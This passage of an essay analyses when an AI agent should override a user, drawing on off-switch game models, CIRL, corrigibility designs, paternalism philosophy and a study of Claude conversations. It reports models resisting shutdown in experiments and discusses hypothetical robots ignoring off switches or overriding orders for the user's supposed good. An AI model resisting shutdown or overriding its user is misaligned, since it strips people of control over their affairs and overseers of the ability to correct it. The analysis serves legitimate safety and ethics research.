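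The maximum likelihood robot also behaves the same way if its designers have the wrong value of *β*, because the error scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and doesn't change which option comes first. Since nobody can be sure the model is right, a method that is second best when it is right may be the safer choice.

Finally, the robot can test its own model. It obeys every order for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that had been the first order it received. A maximum likelihood robot should nearly always pass this check, so repeated failures suggest that its model is missing something. If it fails repeatedly, it keeps obeying permanently; otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

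However, the test only detects orders that no weights could explain, and when a model has many features, some weights will explain almost any order. With ten options and nine or more features, for example, there are nearly always weights that make any given option the best. A detailed model would then pass even if it lacked the one feature someone cares about. The test is therefore less useful to designers who follow the advice to include plenty of features.

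### The off-switch game

A robot might also let the person veto its plan before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot designed to benefit someone has a reason to allow this. The robot can take an action, such as booking a hotel, at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person decide. She knows whether the action would be good for her, while the robot has only probabilities. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses her, including disabling an off switch.

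If the person never makes a mistake, proposing an action to her is never worse than taking it without asking. She will approve a good action and stop a bad one, so even a robot that is 99% sure an action is good can gain by letting her decide. Free information is worth having before a decision for the same reason.

In a simplified version of the game where she can make mistakes, the action is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth zero. She misjudges the action with probability *e*.

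- Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.
- Deferring is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*. The first term covers good actions that she approves, and the second covers bad ones that she approves by mistake.

Deferring is therefore better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability that the robot's plan is bad. So the robot should defer as long as the person is wrong less often than it is.

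| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 60% sure should defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at 95% sure it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. The agents in Ellis and Huang's experiment correctly predicted 74% of people's choices from their earlier ones. If we take that as a rough value for *p*, an agent should override a specific order only if people get more than 26% of such orders wrong. An error rate that high seems unlikely when people are choosing between two lotteries on a screen.

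The robot can only use its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 95% sure that each action it proposes is good, but only 60% of them are, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot expects 9 points from acting and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts. In fact, acting averages 2 points and deferring averages 5, so the person ends up 3 points worse off on average.

In the original game, the person's errors follow a formula like the one used by Milli and colleagues, so she errs less often when more is at stake. The robot's uncertainty about the action's value is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is worthwhile when *σ*² × *s* exceeds |*μ*| × *c*. Here *s* is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *c* is the probability that she reverses what the robot would have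 done. So the robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and when her approval is a good guide to what benefits her. If it is certain, it has reason to defer only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person of limited rationality, and concludes that nobody should build such systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

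Overriding an order is sometimes plainly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. The car has high confidence about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. The traveller's case is quite different because she knows much more than the agent about some of the things that matter to her trip, but an agent with enough confidence could still treat her like the toddler.

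An overconfident robot is hard to correct. Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but it would then make less use of what it knows. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and the losses from extra uncertainty grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

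### Asking and then ignoring the answer

Even small doubts about a person's answer can lead an AI to stop deferring to them. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she will decline in the 10% of cases where she would dislike the hotel.

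Asking gains only half a point because Alice has little to lose if Rob books the wrong hotel. But if she turns down a hotel she would have enjoyed, she loses 45 points on average. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. In the simplified game above, a robot with the same 90% confidence would defer until the error rate exceeded 10%, because good and bad actions there have equal stakes. So whether a machine defers depends on both its confidence and its estimates of how much each outcome matters.

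Neth also separates deferring to someone from learning from them. Rob would be happy to hear Alice's answer if it could then book the hotel anyway. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, it would book whatever she said. The same thing can happen in the simplified game. If a robot is 95% sure of an action and the person errs 10% of the time, then after she says no, it should still be about 68% sure that the action is good:

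0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

Given its assumptions, the robot correctly takes her refusal into account, but it still overrides her. From her point of view, this is hardly better than not being asked.

The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to free engineers from specifying what people want. They could leave the machine uncertain and let people correct it. Neth argues that once answers can mislead, the machine's response depends on its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, and these may be as hard to get right as a specification of what people want. A machine with a strange prior could dismiss a sensible objection as a misleading signal. This would be a nuisance when booking a hotel, but much worse if the machine were about to carry out a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange.

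### When the machine knows something the person does not

A robot may do better by acting alone even if the person makes no errors of judgment. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where each side has information that the other lacks. In one example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

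| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her system is version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her system is version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

In this example, the user gets a better average result if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her. If it always asks whether to run the code, she should say yes only if she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, she still says yes only if she has version 2.0, but the average rises to 1.75.

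But the assistant could also tell her which code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, which is better than either of the other arrangements. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, a rational person can keep the final say without getting a worse result. When communication is more limited, letting the two exchange a little information, or giving the person more information of her own, can counterintuitively make the best possible assistant defer less.

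This result suggests that the traveller's agent should warn her rather than override her. It can tell her everything it knows about the layover in one sentence, and she loses only the time it takes to read it. The case for acting alone is stronger when there is no time to explain, as when a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models it for AI assistants that can see dangers their users can't. The model includes "safety traps", in which an assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted. Similarly, an agent that refuses to buy bad tickets hasn't helped the traveller much if she never gets to make her trip.

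### What happens when the machine has learned all it can

The off-switch game is a small example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework the same four researchers introduced in 2016. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. In CIRL, a person and a robot play a game with a shared payoff, which is the value to the person. Only she knows how to calculate it, so she can choose actions that teach the robot, and the robot has reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a system called AssistanceZero was the first method for solving such games at scale. It helped players of the building game Minecraft in a setting with more than 10^400 possible goals.

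Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot's willingness to accept correction depends on its software being right. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. It can learn about those preferences from her orders. But in 10% of cases a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

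A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever she orders. In 5% of all cases she loses 50 as a result, which lowers her average result by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, she would be better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot calculates that ignoring it is worthwhile. Learning more about her doesn't help either, because the stronger the evidence that the risky action would be a disaster for her, the closer the value the robot calculates for that action gets to 54.

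If programmers instead make the robot shut down on command, regardless of its calculations, the person can guarantee herself an average of 0.9. But a robot that knows about this rule may find a way to avoid situations where she can use the switch. If they reward it for shutting down, even a working robot might switch itself off. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it.

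The ten-round test that Milli and colleagues propose would not catch every such error either. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. Suppose a booking agent doesn't distinguish refundable from nonrefundable tickets. The traveller orders a refundable ticket ten times, and the agent's records show that it predicted every order correctly. The agent then takes over and buys nonrefundable tickets.

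A later paper, *Human Control* (2023), gives sufficient conditions for relying on a CIRL robot to shut down. They include that the person never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows everything she has observed. Few real users and machines would meet both of these conditions.

A second objection is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was responding to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. A robot that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it expects to do better than its owner once it has finished learning.

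Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has good reason to ask people about colours. But if its model doesn't include the possibility that people don't want the paperclips, it can't learn this from their answers.

Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that this is misspecification again. If the possibilities the robot considers include a person's true preferences, a robot that has finished learning will pursue what she wants, and will stop deferring only because it no longer needs to. That is right in principle, but nobody knows how to write a list of possibilities that is sure to include the true one. Even a complete list may not be enough, because different combinations of goals and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. A robot could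 therefore finish learning and be very confident but wrong about what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A record of someone's purchases is such a source, and so is a model trained on millions of other people's choices. These sources can make an agent's estimates more accurate, but they also make it more confident, which gives it less reason to defer to the person. If its confidence grows faster than its accuracy, the person ends up worse off than if the agent had known less.

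### Making obedience the goal

If an agent's goal were to follow instructions, it would not need to calculate whether obeying them gives a better result. Seth Herd compared such a system to a good employee in a May 2024 essay, and has since reassessed the idea in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. Herd now thinks this goal will be harder to achieve than he first expected, but also more likely to be the one developers try. They already train models to follow instructions, and this goal would leave them in control. People could correct the system as they went along, rather than needing to get its values right at the first attempt, and could tell it to be honest and to check before acting.

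A system that cares only about its latest instruction could resist receiving a new one, because a new instruction might stop it from completing the task. Herd suggests making it more important to accept future instructions than to finish the current one. But then the system might refuse to shut down, since it can't follow any instructions while it is off. So developers would need to rank shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third. Herd admits this ranking feels like a "clumsy hack", though current models are fairly good at handling priorities.

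Language models have already shown a mild version of this conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

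Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown entirely once the instructions explained how to allow it. The models had received two conflicting instructions, and clarifying which one took priority was enough to stop most of them from resisting. This is encouraging for instruction-following as a goal, although the experiment involved no serious stakes.

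Herd also raises problems with the people who give the instructions. The system has to know whose orders to follow, what to do when those people disagree, and how to recognise an impostor. Their orders may also be foolish or malicious. Developers therefore train models to refuse harmful requests as well as to follow instructions, and Herd worries about how a system that can reason and remember will resolve the conflict between these two aims over time. Few of these problems arise when the traveller books a flight for herself, but a developer has to choose one design for all its users.

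*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a mathematical design for an agent that puts deference first. The design gives the agent five scores: for waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task well. It weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round off-switch game, such an agent always waits, however confident it is and however error-prone the person is. When the agent learns the scores from data and gets them slightly wrong, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that falls as the errors get smaller.

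In the simplified game, this agent would still defer when it was 99% sure it was right and the person erred 10% of the time. Deferring would lose her 0.9 points on average if the agent's confidence was justified, but gain her 3 if the agent was actually right only 60% of the time.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can obey a person perfectly and leave them worse off, or ignore them and leave them better off. To guarantee a benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume, among other things, that the person will always stop an action when switching the agent off would be better. So the design relies on the person's judgment instead of the machine's, which is an advantage only if the person judges reasonably well.

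Guarantees like this usually make a system less useful, and researchers call this loss a safety tax. Thorstad describes agents that other researchers trained to have no preference between being switched off early and running for longer. The agents collected coins in a small grid, and pressing a button could give them extra time. They chose at random between short and long runs, even when a longer run would have let them collect many more coins. Thorstad doubts that the evidence for machines resisting shutdown in a catastrophe is strong enough to justify such losses.

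He also points out that an agent's preferences can change when someone makes a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk than leave it, but when Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. A request also carries information, especially an emphatic one. "The cheapest, and I don't care how long it takes" is much less likely to be a slip than "the cheapest", so an agent should not assume the same error rate for both.

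An agent that cares about a person's preferences may therefore want to follow her order even when it would have chosen differently for her. A traveller may also mind being overruled. The off-switch game leaves this out, since its payoff depends only on whether the action goes ahead and how good it is. Suppose that acting without the traveller's approval takes 1 point off her payoff in the simplified game, whatever the outcome. Deferring is then better while *e* is less than 1 − *p* + 0.1, so an agent that is 95% sure should defer to someone who errs less than 15% of the time, compared with the 5% limit without this penalty. If being overruled takes off 10 points, the agent should never act without her approval, because even a good result would then be worth nothing to her.

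## Paternalism and a person's right to decide

Suppose the traveller writes "the cheapest, and I don't care how long it takes", but her agent buys the $900 direct flight instead of the $650 one with the long layover, because it predicts that she will be glad of the sleep. She lands rested and would say the extra $250 was well spent. According to premise 5, the agent did what a helper should do. She could still be angry with it, even though she agrees that its prediction was right.

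The off-switch game can represent her anger only as a lower payoff. Whether her anger is justified is a moral question, which philosophers have mostly discussed in work on paternalism.

### What counts as paternalism

According to Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will promote the other's welfare, interests or values. The agent's purchase meets all three conditions. If the agent had bought the more expensive ticket to earn its maker a commission, that would have been self-dealing rather than paternalism.

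Soft paternalists, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg called them, would interfere only when someone may not be acting knowingly and voluntarily. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody there can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. On the soft view, the traveller's agent could delay the purchase until it had told her about the layover, but it could not buy a different ticket once she had read the warning and repeated her order.

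Paternalism can be about means or ends. Someone who cares more about safety than convenience but never wears a seatbelt is choosing a poor means to their own end, and a paternalist about means would make them wear one. A motorcyclist who cares more about the wind in their hair than about safety isn't making that mistake by riding without a helmet, so only a paternalist about ends would force them to wear one.

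Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's "nudges" are meant to steer people towards better means of getting what they already want. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any, as when a cafeteria puts the healthy food at eye level. An agent that lists the direct flight first is nudging the traveller, who can still book the other one. This may not be paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because it hardly interferes with her liberty. If she mainly wants to arrive fit for a meeting, overriding her request also corrects only her means, which helps to explain why premise 5 can seem harmless.

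Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for the adult's own good. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The first is the utilitarian argument that interference usually does more harm than good, largely because people know their own circumstances best. The second rests on the value of free choice itself. Mill wrote that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode".

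An accurate machine would weaken the utilitarian argument against paternalism. Mill had in mind lawmakers and neighbours, who knew little about the people they wanted to improve, while an AI agent may have ten years of someone's bookings. Dworkin adds that a utilitarian argument can establish only a presumption against interference. If the prediction is right, the case against overriding someone's instructions rests almost entirely on the value of choosing for oneself. Even that value permits some paternalism. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom to make any later choices, but someone who books a bad flight keeps that freedom.

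Followers of Immanuel Kant object to paternalism partly because it usually works by force or deception. An agent can hardly override a request without using a mild form of one or the other. If it announces its plan before paying, the traveller can say no, and the agent must then either give way or proceed against her refusal. If it doesn't announce the plan, it relies on her ignorance.

### Serving a person's own preferences

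People who favour overriding have a good answer to much of this. We resent paternalism mainly because it forces someone else's values on us, as when a doctor who thinks a long life matters more than wine locks up the wine. A behaviour-trained agent can work out what a person wants and supply it without having any opinion about wine, so it doesn't impose anyone else's values. On this view, the agent is no more paternalistic than a secretary who corrects a date in the boss's letter.

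The agent would be an improvement on the doctor, but Dworkin's definition covers even acts meant to promote a person's own values. *Internal and External Paternalism* adopts a definition under which interference for someone's good is paternalistic if it is against their will, without their consent, or contrary to their preferences. Any one of these is enough, so an agent could serve someone's preferences perfectly and still be paternalistic. Definitions don't show that such an agent does anything wrong, though, and particular cases are a better test.

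#### The waiter

A regular customer orders the sole. The waiter has served her fifty times, knows she would enjoy the lamb more, and brings her the lamb. She does enjoy it more. Most people would probably say the waiter should have brought the sole, or at least recommended the lamb before she ordered.

Small changes to the story change that verdict. If the kitchen runs out of sole while she is outside on the phone, bringing the lamb is thoughtful. If she can't read the menu and points at the tripe while describing a steak, a waiter who brings steak has understood her. And if she says "bring me whatever you think" after years of good suggestions, the waiter can bring lamb every week. The waiter may know her tastes equally well in every version, but the original is the only one in which the waiter overrides a decision she has made.

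We may dislike the original waiter partly because real waiters guess badly, so we have learned to want what we ordered. A defender of premise 5 could say this is the only reason. But that doesn't explain why saying "bring me whatever you think" makes such a difference, since saying it doesn't improve the waiter's guesses.

#### The cigarette

A woman who has smoked for ten years tells a friend on Sunday that she is quitting. On Wednesday, after a bad day at work, she asks him for a cigarette. He has good reason to think she will regret it, and many people would admire him for hesitating or even refusing.

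This is a better case for setting a request aside, but her past behaviour doesn't support doing so. A model trained on her ten years of smoking would predict that she wants the cigarette, which is what she asks for. The only evidence against this is what she said on Sunday. Her friend is weighing one of her statements against another, so the case supports taking people's resolutions seriously rather than trusting predictions over words.

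It also matters how he refuses. If he keeps his own cigarettes in his pocket, she can still buy some at the corner shop, but if he takes hers out of her bag, he is interfering with her property. A shopping agent that openly declines to order cigarettes is like the friend who keeps his own, because she can still order them elsewhere. An agent that secretly cancels her order is like the friend who goes through her bag, and one that spends the money on nicotine patches instead interferes even more.

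#### Ulysses

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them not to release him however much he begs. When he hears the song and signals to be untied, they tie him tighter. The crew are clearly right to disobey, but they aren't overriding him, because he told them in advance to do it. They don't need to work out what he wants, so sailors who had met him that morning could have done the same.

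Ulysses also limited his order to a named danger, and it lapsed once the ship was out of earshot. It would not have entitled the crew to keep him tied up the next day because they disliked his course. The woman who said "I'm quitting" was telling her friend about her plans. If she had said "don't give me one, even if I ask", she would have given him an order like Ulysses's. The snack lover who tells a shopping agent to buy only small bags may or may not mean it as that kind of order, and the agent could ask when the rule is set up.

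Some philosophers don't require an actual order. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a contractualist view, paternalism is justified if we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. We might all agree to compulsory seatbelts, for instance, because we know that we care too little about the future. This reasoning suits dangers and weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. In the case of one traveller's ticket, however, it rests on the claim that she would have agreed, and she may reasonably object that she never actually agreed.

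### A request is also a decision

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines whether it matters that someone would have agreed to something. Philosophers call actual consent a normative power because people can use it to change what others are permitted to do. If a neighbour agrees to let someone take her car, for example, taking it is borrowing rather than theft. A power has this effect only when it is used, just as a runner who would have won under different conditions doesn't get the medal. By this reasoning, consent that someone would have given is not even a weak form of consent.

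Hypothetical consent can also look redundant. If an unconscious patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, then her wish to live already seems reason enough to treat her. Enoch replies that doctors don't need to know which reason she would have had. She might have agreed out of love for her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, but in either case she would have said yes, so the treatment would be permissible.

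Enoch then compares a Christian Scientist who would refuse a transfusion because of her religion with a man who would refuse because he is terrified of needles. If both arrive unconscious, Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but finds it at least more troubling to treat the believer. Her refusal would come from a commitment central to how she sees herself, whereas he may see his fear as something he would rather be rid of, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict sees his craving.

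Enoch calls the concern here non-alienation, meaning that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can satisfy this concern, because anyone who knows an unconscious patient's commitments can act on them.

Autonomy also includes what Enoch calls sovereignty, or having the final say over certain matters. In his example, his daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but if he insists that it is his body and his life and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy. This is true even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments and he would have decided otherwise under better conditions.

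An accurate model of someone's values could be extremely useful for non-alienation, but no improvement in its accuracy would help with sovereignty, because the model estimates what the person would decide and sovereignty concerns whose decision it is. The traveller's request is evidence of what she wants (premise 1), but it is also her decision about her own money and time, and it is what permits the agent to use her card. Enoch's daughter only holds on to the salt, whereas an agent that buys the $900 ticket spends the traveller's money on something she did not authorise.

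Respecting someone's decision can require interpreting it. If a composer has made an obvious slip in a score, correcting it may respect her authority over her music. If she insists that it isn't a mistake, other people can argue with her, or even change the score out of loyalty to her deeper aims, but Enoch says they can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty. An agent that corrects the wrong month in a request is similarly fixing a slip, unless the user has already confirmed that she meant that month.

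Sovereignty is less of an obstacle when the person can't be asked. A passenger may gently wake a stranger at the train's last stop, assuming the stranger would want this. If an airline cancels a user's flight while she is asleep, her agent could rebook her on similar grounds, and doctors try to do something similar for patients who can't speak. When the person can be asked, though, correctly guessing her answer may not be enough. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking.

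These arguments don't show that a request must always be followed. Enoch is unsure whether doctors may treat the needle-anxious man while he is conscious and refusing. He also leaves open whether sovereignty matters in itself, or only because people who make their own decisions usually end up living by their own commitments. If it matters only for that reason, it mainly protects people from others' bad guesses about their commitments, and it would matter less as those guesses improved.

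That is probably the best way to defend premise 5. A defender would then have to explain why Enoch's complaint about the salt seems fair even though his daughter is right about his health and none of his deep commitments is at stake. Readers who think he has nothing to complain about will find premise 5 much easier to accept.

### Authority for the better judge

A theory of authority from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz seems to give the machine a stronger claim. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. On Raz's "service conception", authority is legitimate when it serves the people who are subject to it. *The Service Conception*, a discussion of this view, includes two conditions:

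- the normal justification thesis: the person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority's commands guide her;
- the independence condition: on the matter in question, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

A climber clearly should follow a mountain guide's orders in a storm. She already has reason to get down alive, she is more likely to do so if she obeys, and choosing her own route matters less than surviving.

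An agent with better judgment would seem to qualify too. The traveller has her own reasons to save money and to sleep before the meeting, and we have assumed that she would do better by following the agent. Choosing one's own flight is also not important in the way that choosing one's own spouse is. Raz's view therefore seems to favour deferring to the agent on the kind of errands people give it, which is a serious challenge to the idea that respect for autonomy obviously protects every request.

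It does not, however, justify an override. Raz's conditions concern a person who lets an authority guide her. If they are met, the traveller might have good reason to take the agent's advice, or to let it choose all her flights. But an agent that quietly buys a different ticket hasn't directed her to do anything, so she has nothing to follow. If it advises her and she refuses, she may be making a mistake by her own standards, but a further argument is needed to show that the agent may then act in her place.

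Raz's critics doubt that better judgment creates authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that it is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose a woman would save far more if she did whatever her brother-in-law, an accountant, told her to do. She would be wise to listen, but he has no standing to give her orders, let alone move her savings. *The Role of Authority* makes the related point that being able to play a role is not enough to establish authority, just as the best referee in the stadium can't award a penalty from the stands. If these critics are right, an AI agent needs the user to appoint it, and she can decide how much authority to give it.

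### Why a good prediction may still make a bad policy

So far we have assumed that the prediction is right, but users can't assume that about their own agents' predictions. AI agents strengthen a practical objection that Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates from the claim that paternalism violates a right. Even if some paternalistic acts do good, a policy of permitting paternalism may do more harm in the long run than a strict refusal.

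The user can't check the claim that the agent knew better. Once it has bought the direct flight, nobody will find out how the layover would have gone. She might have slept well at an airport hotel, but she has only the agent's account of that option.

An override can also corrupt the evidence that would have revealed a mistake. Suppose the traveller took the faster option on 16 of her last 20 trips. Her circumstances then change, and she asks for the cheapest flight five times in a row.

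| What the agent does with the five requests | Faster flights in her record afterwards |
|---|---|
| Obeys them | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Overrides them and leaves these trips out of the record | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Overrides them and counts the purchases as her choices | 21 of 25 (84%) |

If the agent obeys, a model fitted to her bookings can start to detect the change. If it overrides her and records the results as her choices, each override makes the next one look better justified. Leaving the overridden trips out of the record prevents this, but her old bookings still outweigh her instructions, and she can change the record only by booking flights without the agent. The man who gave up wine would have the same problem.

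The company that runs the agent may also profit from the more expensive ticket. When a user orders the cheapest flight and gets one for $900, she can see that something is wrong. But if the agent is allowed to override her, the company can always say she really wanted the $900 flight. She would have no easy way to tell an honest prediction from a deal with the airline. Enoch notes that even if people's deep commitments matter morally, we may not want the state to diagnose them. It seems wise to be at least as careful about letting companies do so when they have something to sell.

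#### Preferences that the system has shaped

Predictions can also come true because the system has changed the person. Suppose that a music service chooses what a man hears at home, and its developers reward it for playing what he would have picked himself. He would pick jazz 60% of the time, so a service that always plays jazz is right 60% of the time. After a year of nothing but jazz, he has half forgotten his other records and would pick jazz 90% of the time. The service is now right 90% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about him. Nobody had to plan this, because the service is rewarded for matching his choices even when it has changed them.

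He may well be happy with the result. The service suits him very well by his current standards, even though it narrowed his taste by the standards he had at the start. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle which standards should count.

His approval afterwards doesn't settle the question either. Enoch considers a Christian Scientist who wakes up glad that the doctors gave her blood. He still thinks there was more reason to hesitate over her than over the anxious man. In a later paper, *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch proposes that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it. By that test, a taste that a company created by deceiving its customers might not be autonomous. The test is less useful in the kitchen example, where a scoring rule narrowed the man's taste and it is hard to say that anyone wronged him.

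### Evidence from conversations with Claude

There is some evidence of what happens when people let an AI system make judgments for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not the user's own, or with actions that didn't fit the user's values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values are or what the user did next. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers described patterns using machine-written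 summaries of groups of similar conversations.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
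| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases are rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. The problems were also concentrated in personal matters, where the right answer is hardest to determine. Actual harm is probably undercounted, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

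The study did not measure cases where an AI overrode a user's request. In most of the conversations flagged for value judgments or actions, users had asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?". Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users could read the messages before sending them, but an agent that acted against their requests would take away even that chance to notice a problem.

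Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A developer who relied on ratings to learn whether users welcomed being overridden could miss some of the worst cases, because people don't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed.

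Sharma and colleagues suggest another reading of the ratings, that people may have a robust desire to defer, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. The measurements are also rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still often disagree. The flagged share of rated conversations rose during 2025. The researchers could not determine why, but a change in who was giving feedback could explain at least part of the increase.

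### Proposals for AI that looks after its users

If users can't always tell when a system is serving them badly, one remedy is to give its makers a duty of care. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes treating conversational agents as fiduciaries. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or an investment adviser, to act loyally in a client's interests because the client depends on their expertise. A fiduciary agent would have to protect its user's private information and would not try to prolong conversations at the expense of the user's well-being. It would also disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if a payday lender funded the platform, the agent would have to reveal this to anyone who asked about small-business loans.

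These duties directly address the risk that a provider's interests will influence the agent's choices. They are less clear about what to do when the user's request conflicts with the user's interests. Erickson says that a fiduciary agent might not fulfil every request and would refuse to give advice on self-harm. It would still answer a question about vapes, perhaps with a warning, because it should be an adviser rather than a moral authority. Erickson suggests deciding when the agent should refuse by considering how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it would affect anyone else.

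Fiduciaries differ in how much they can decide for the people they serve. A lawyer can advise against a settlement, but the client decides whether to accept it. Parents and guardians, whom Erickson also lists as fiduciaries, make decisions for the children in their care. An agent modelled on a lawyer would warn the traveller about the layover and then buy the ticket she asked for, while one modelled on a guardian might buy her the other ticket. Erickson's remarks about user autonomy fit the lawyer model better, but a law imposing a duty to serve users' "best interests" would need to specify which model applies.

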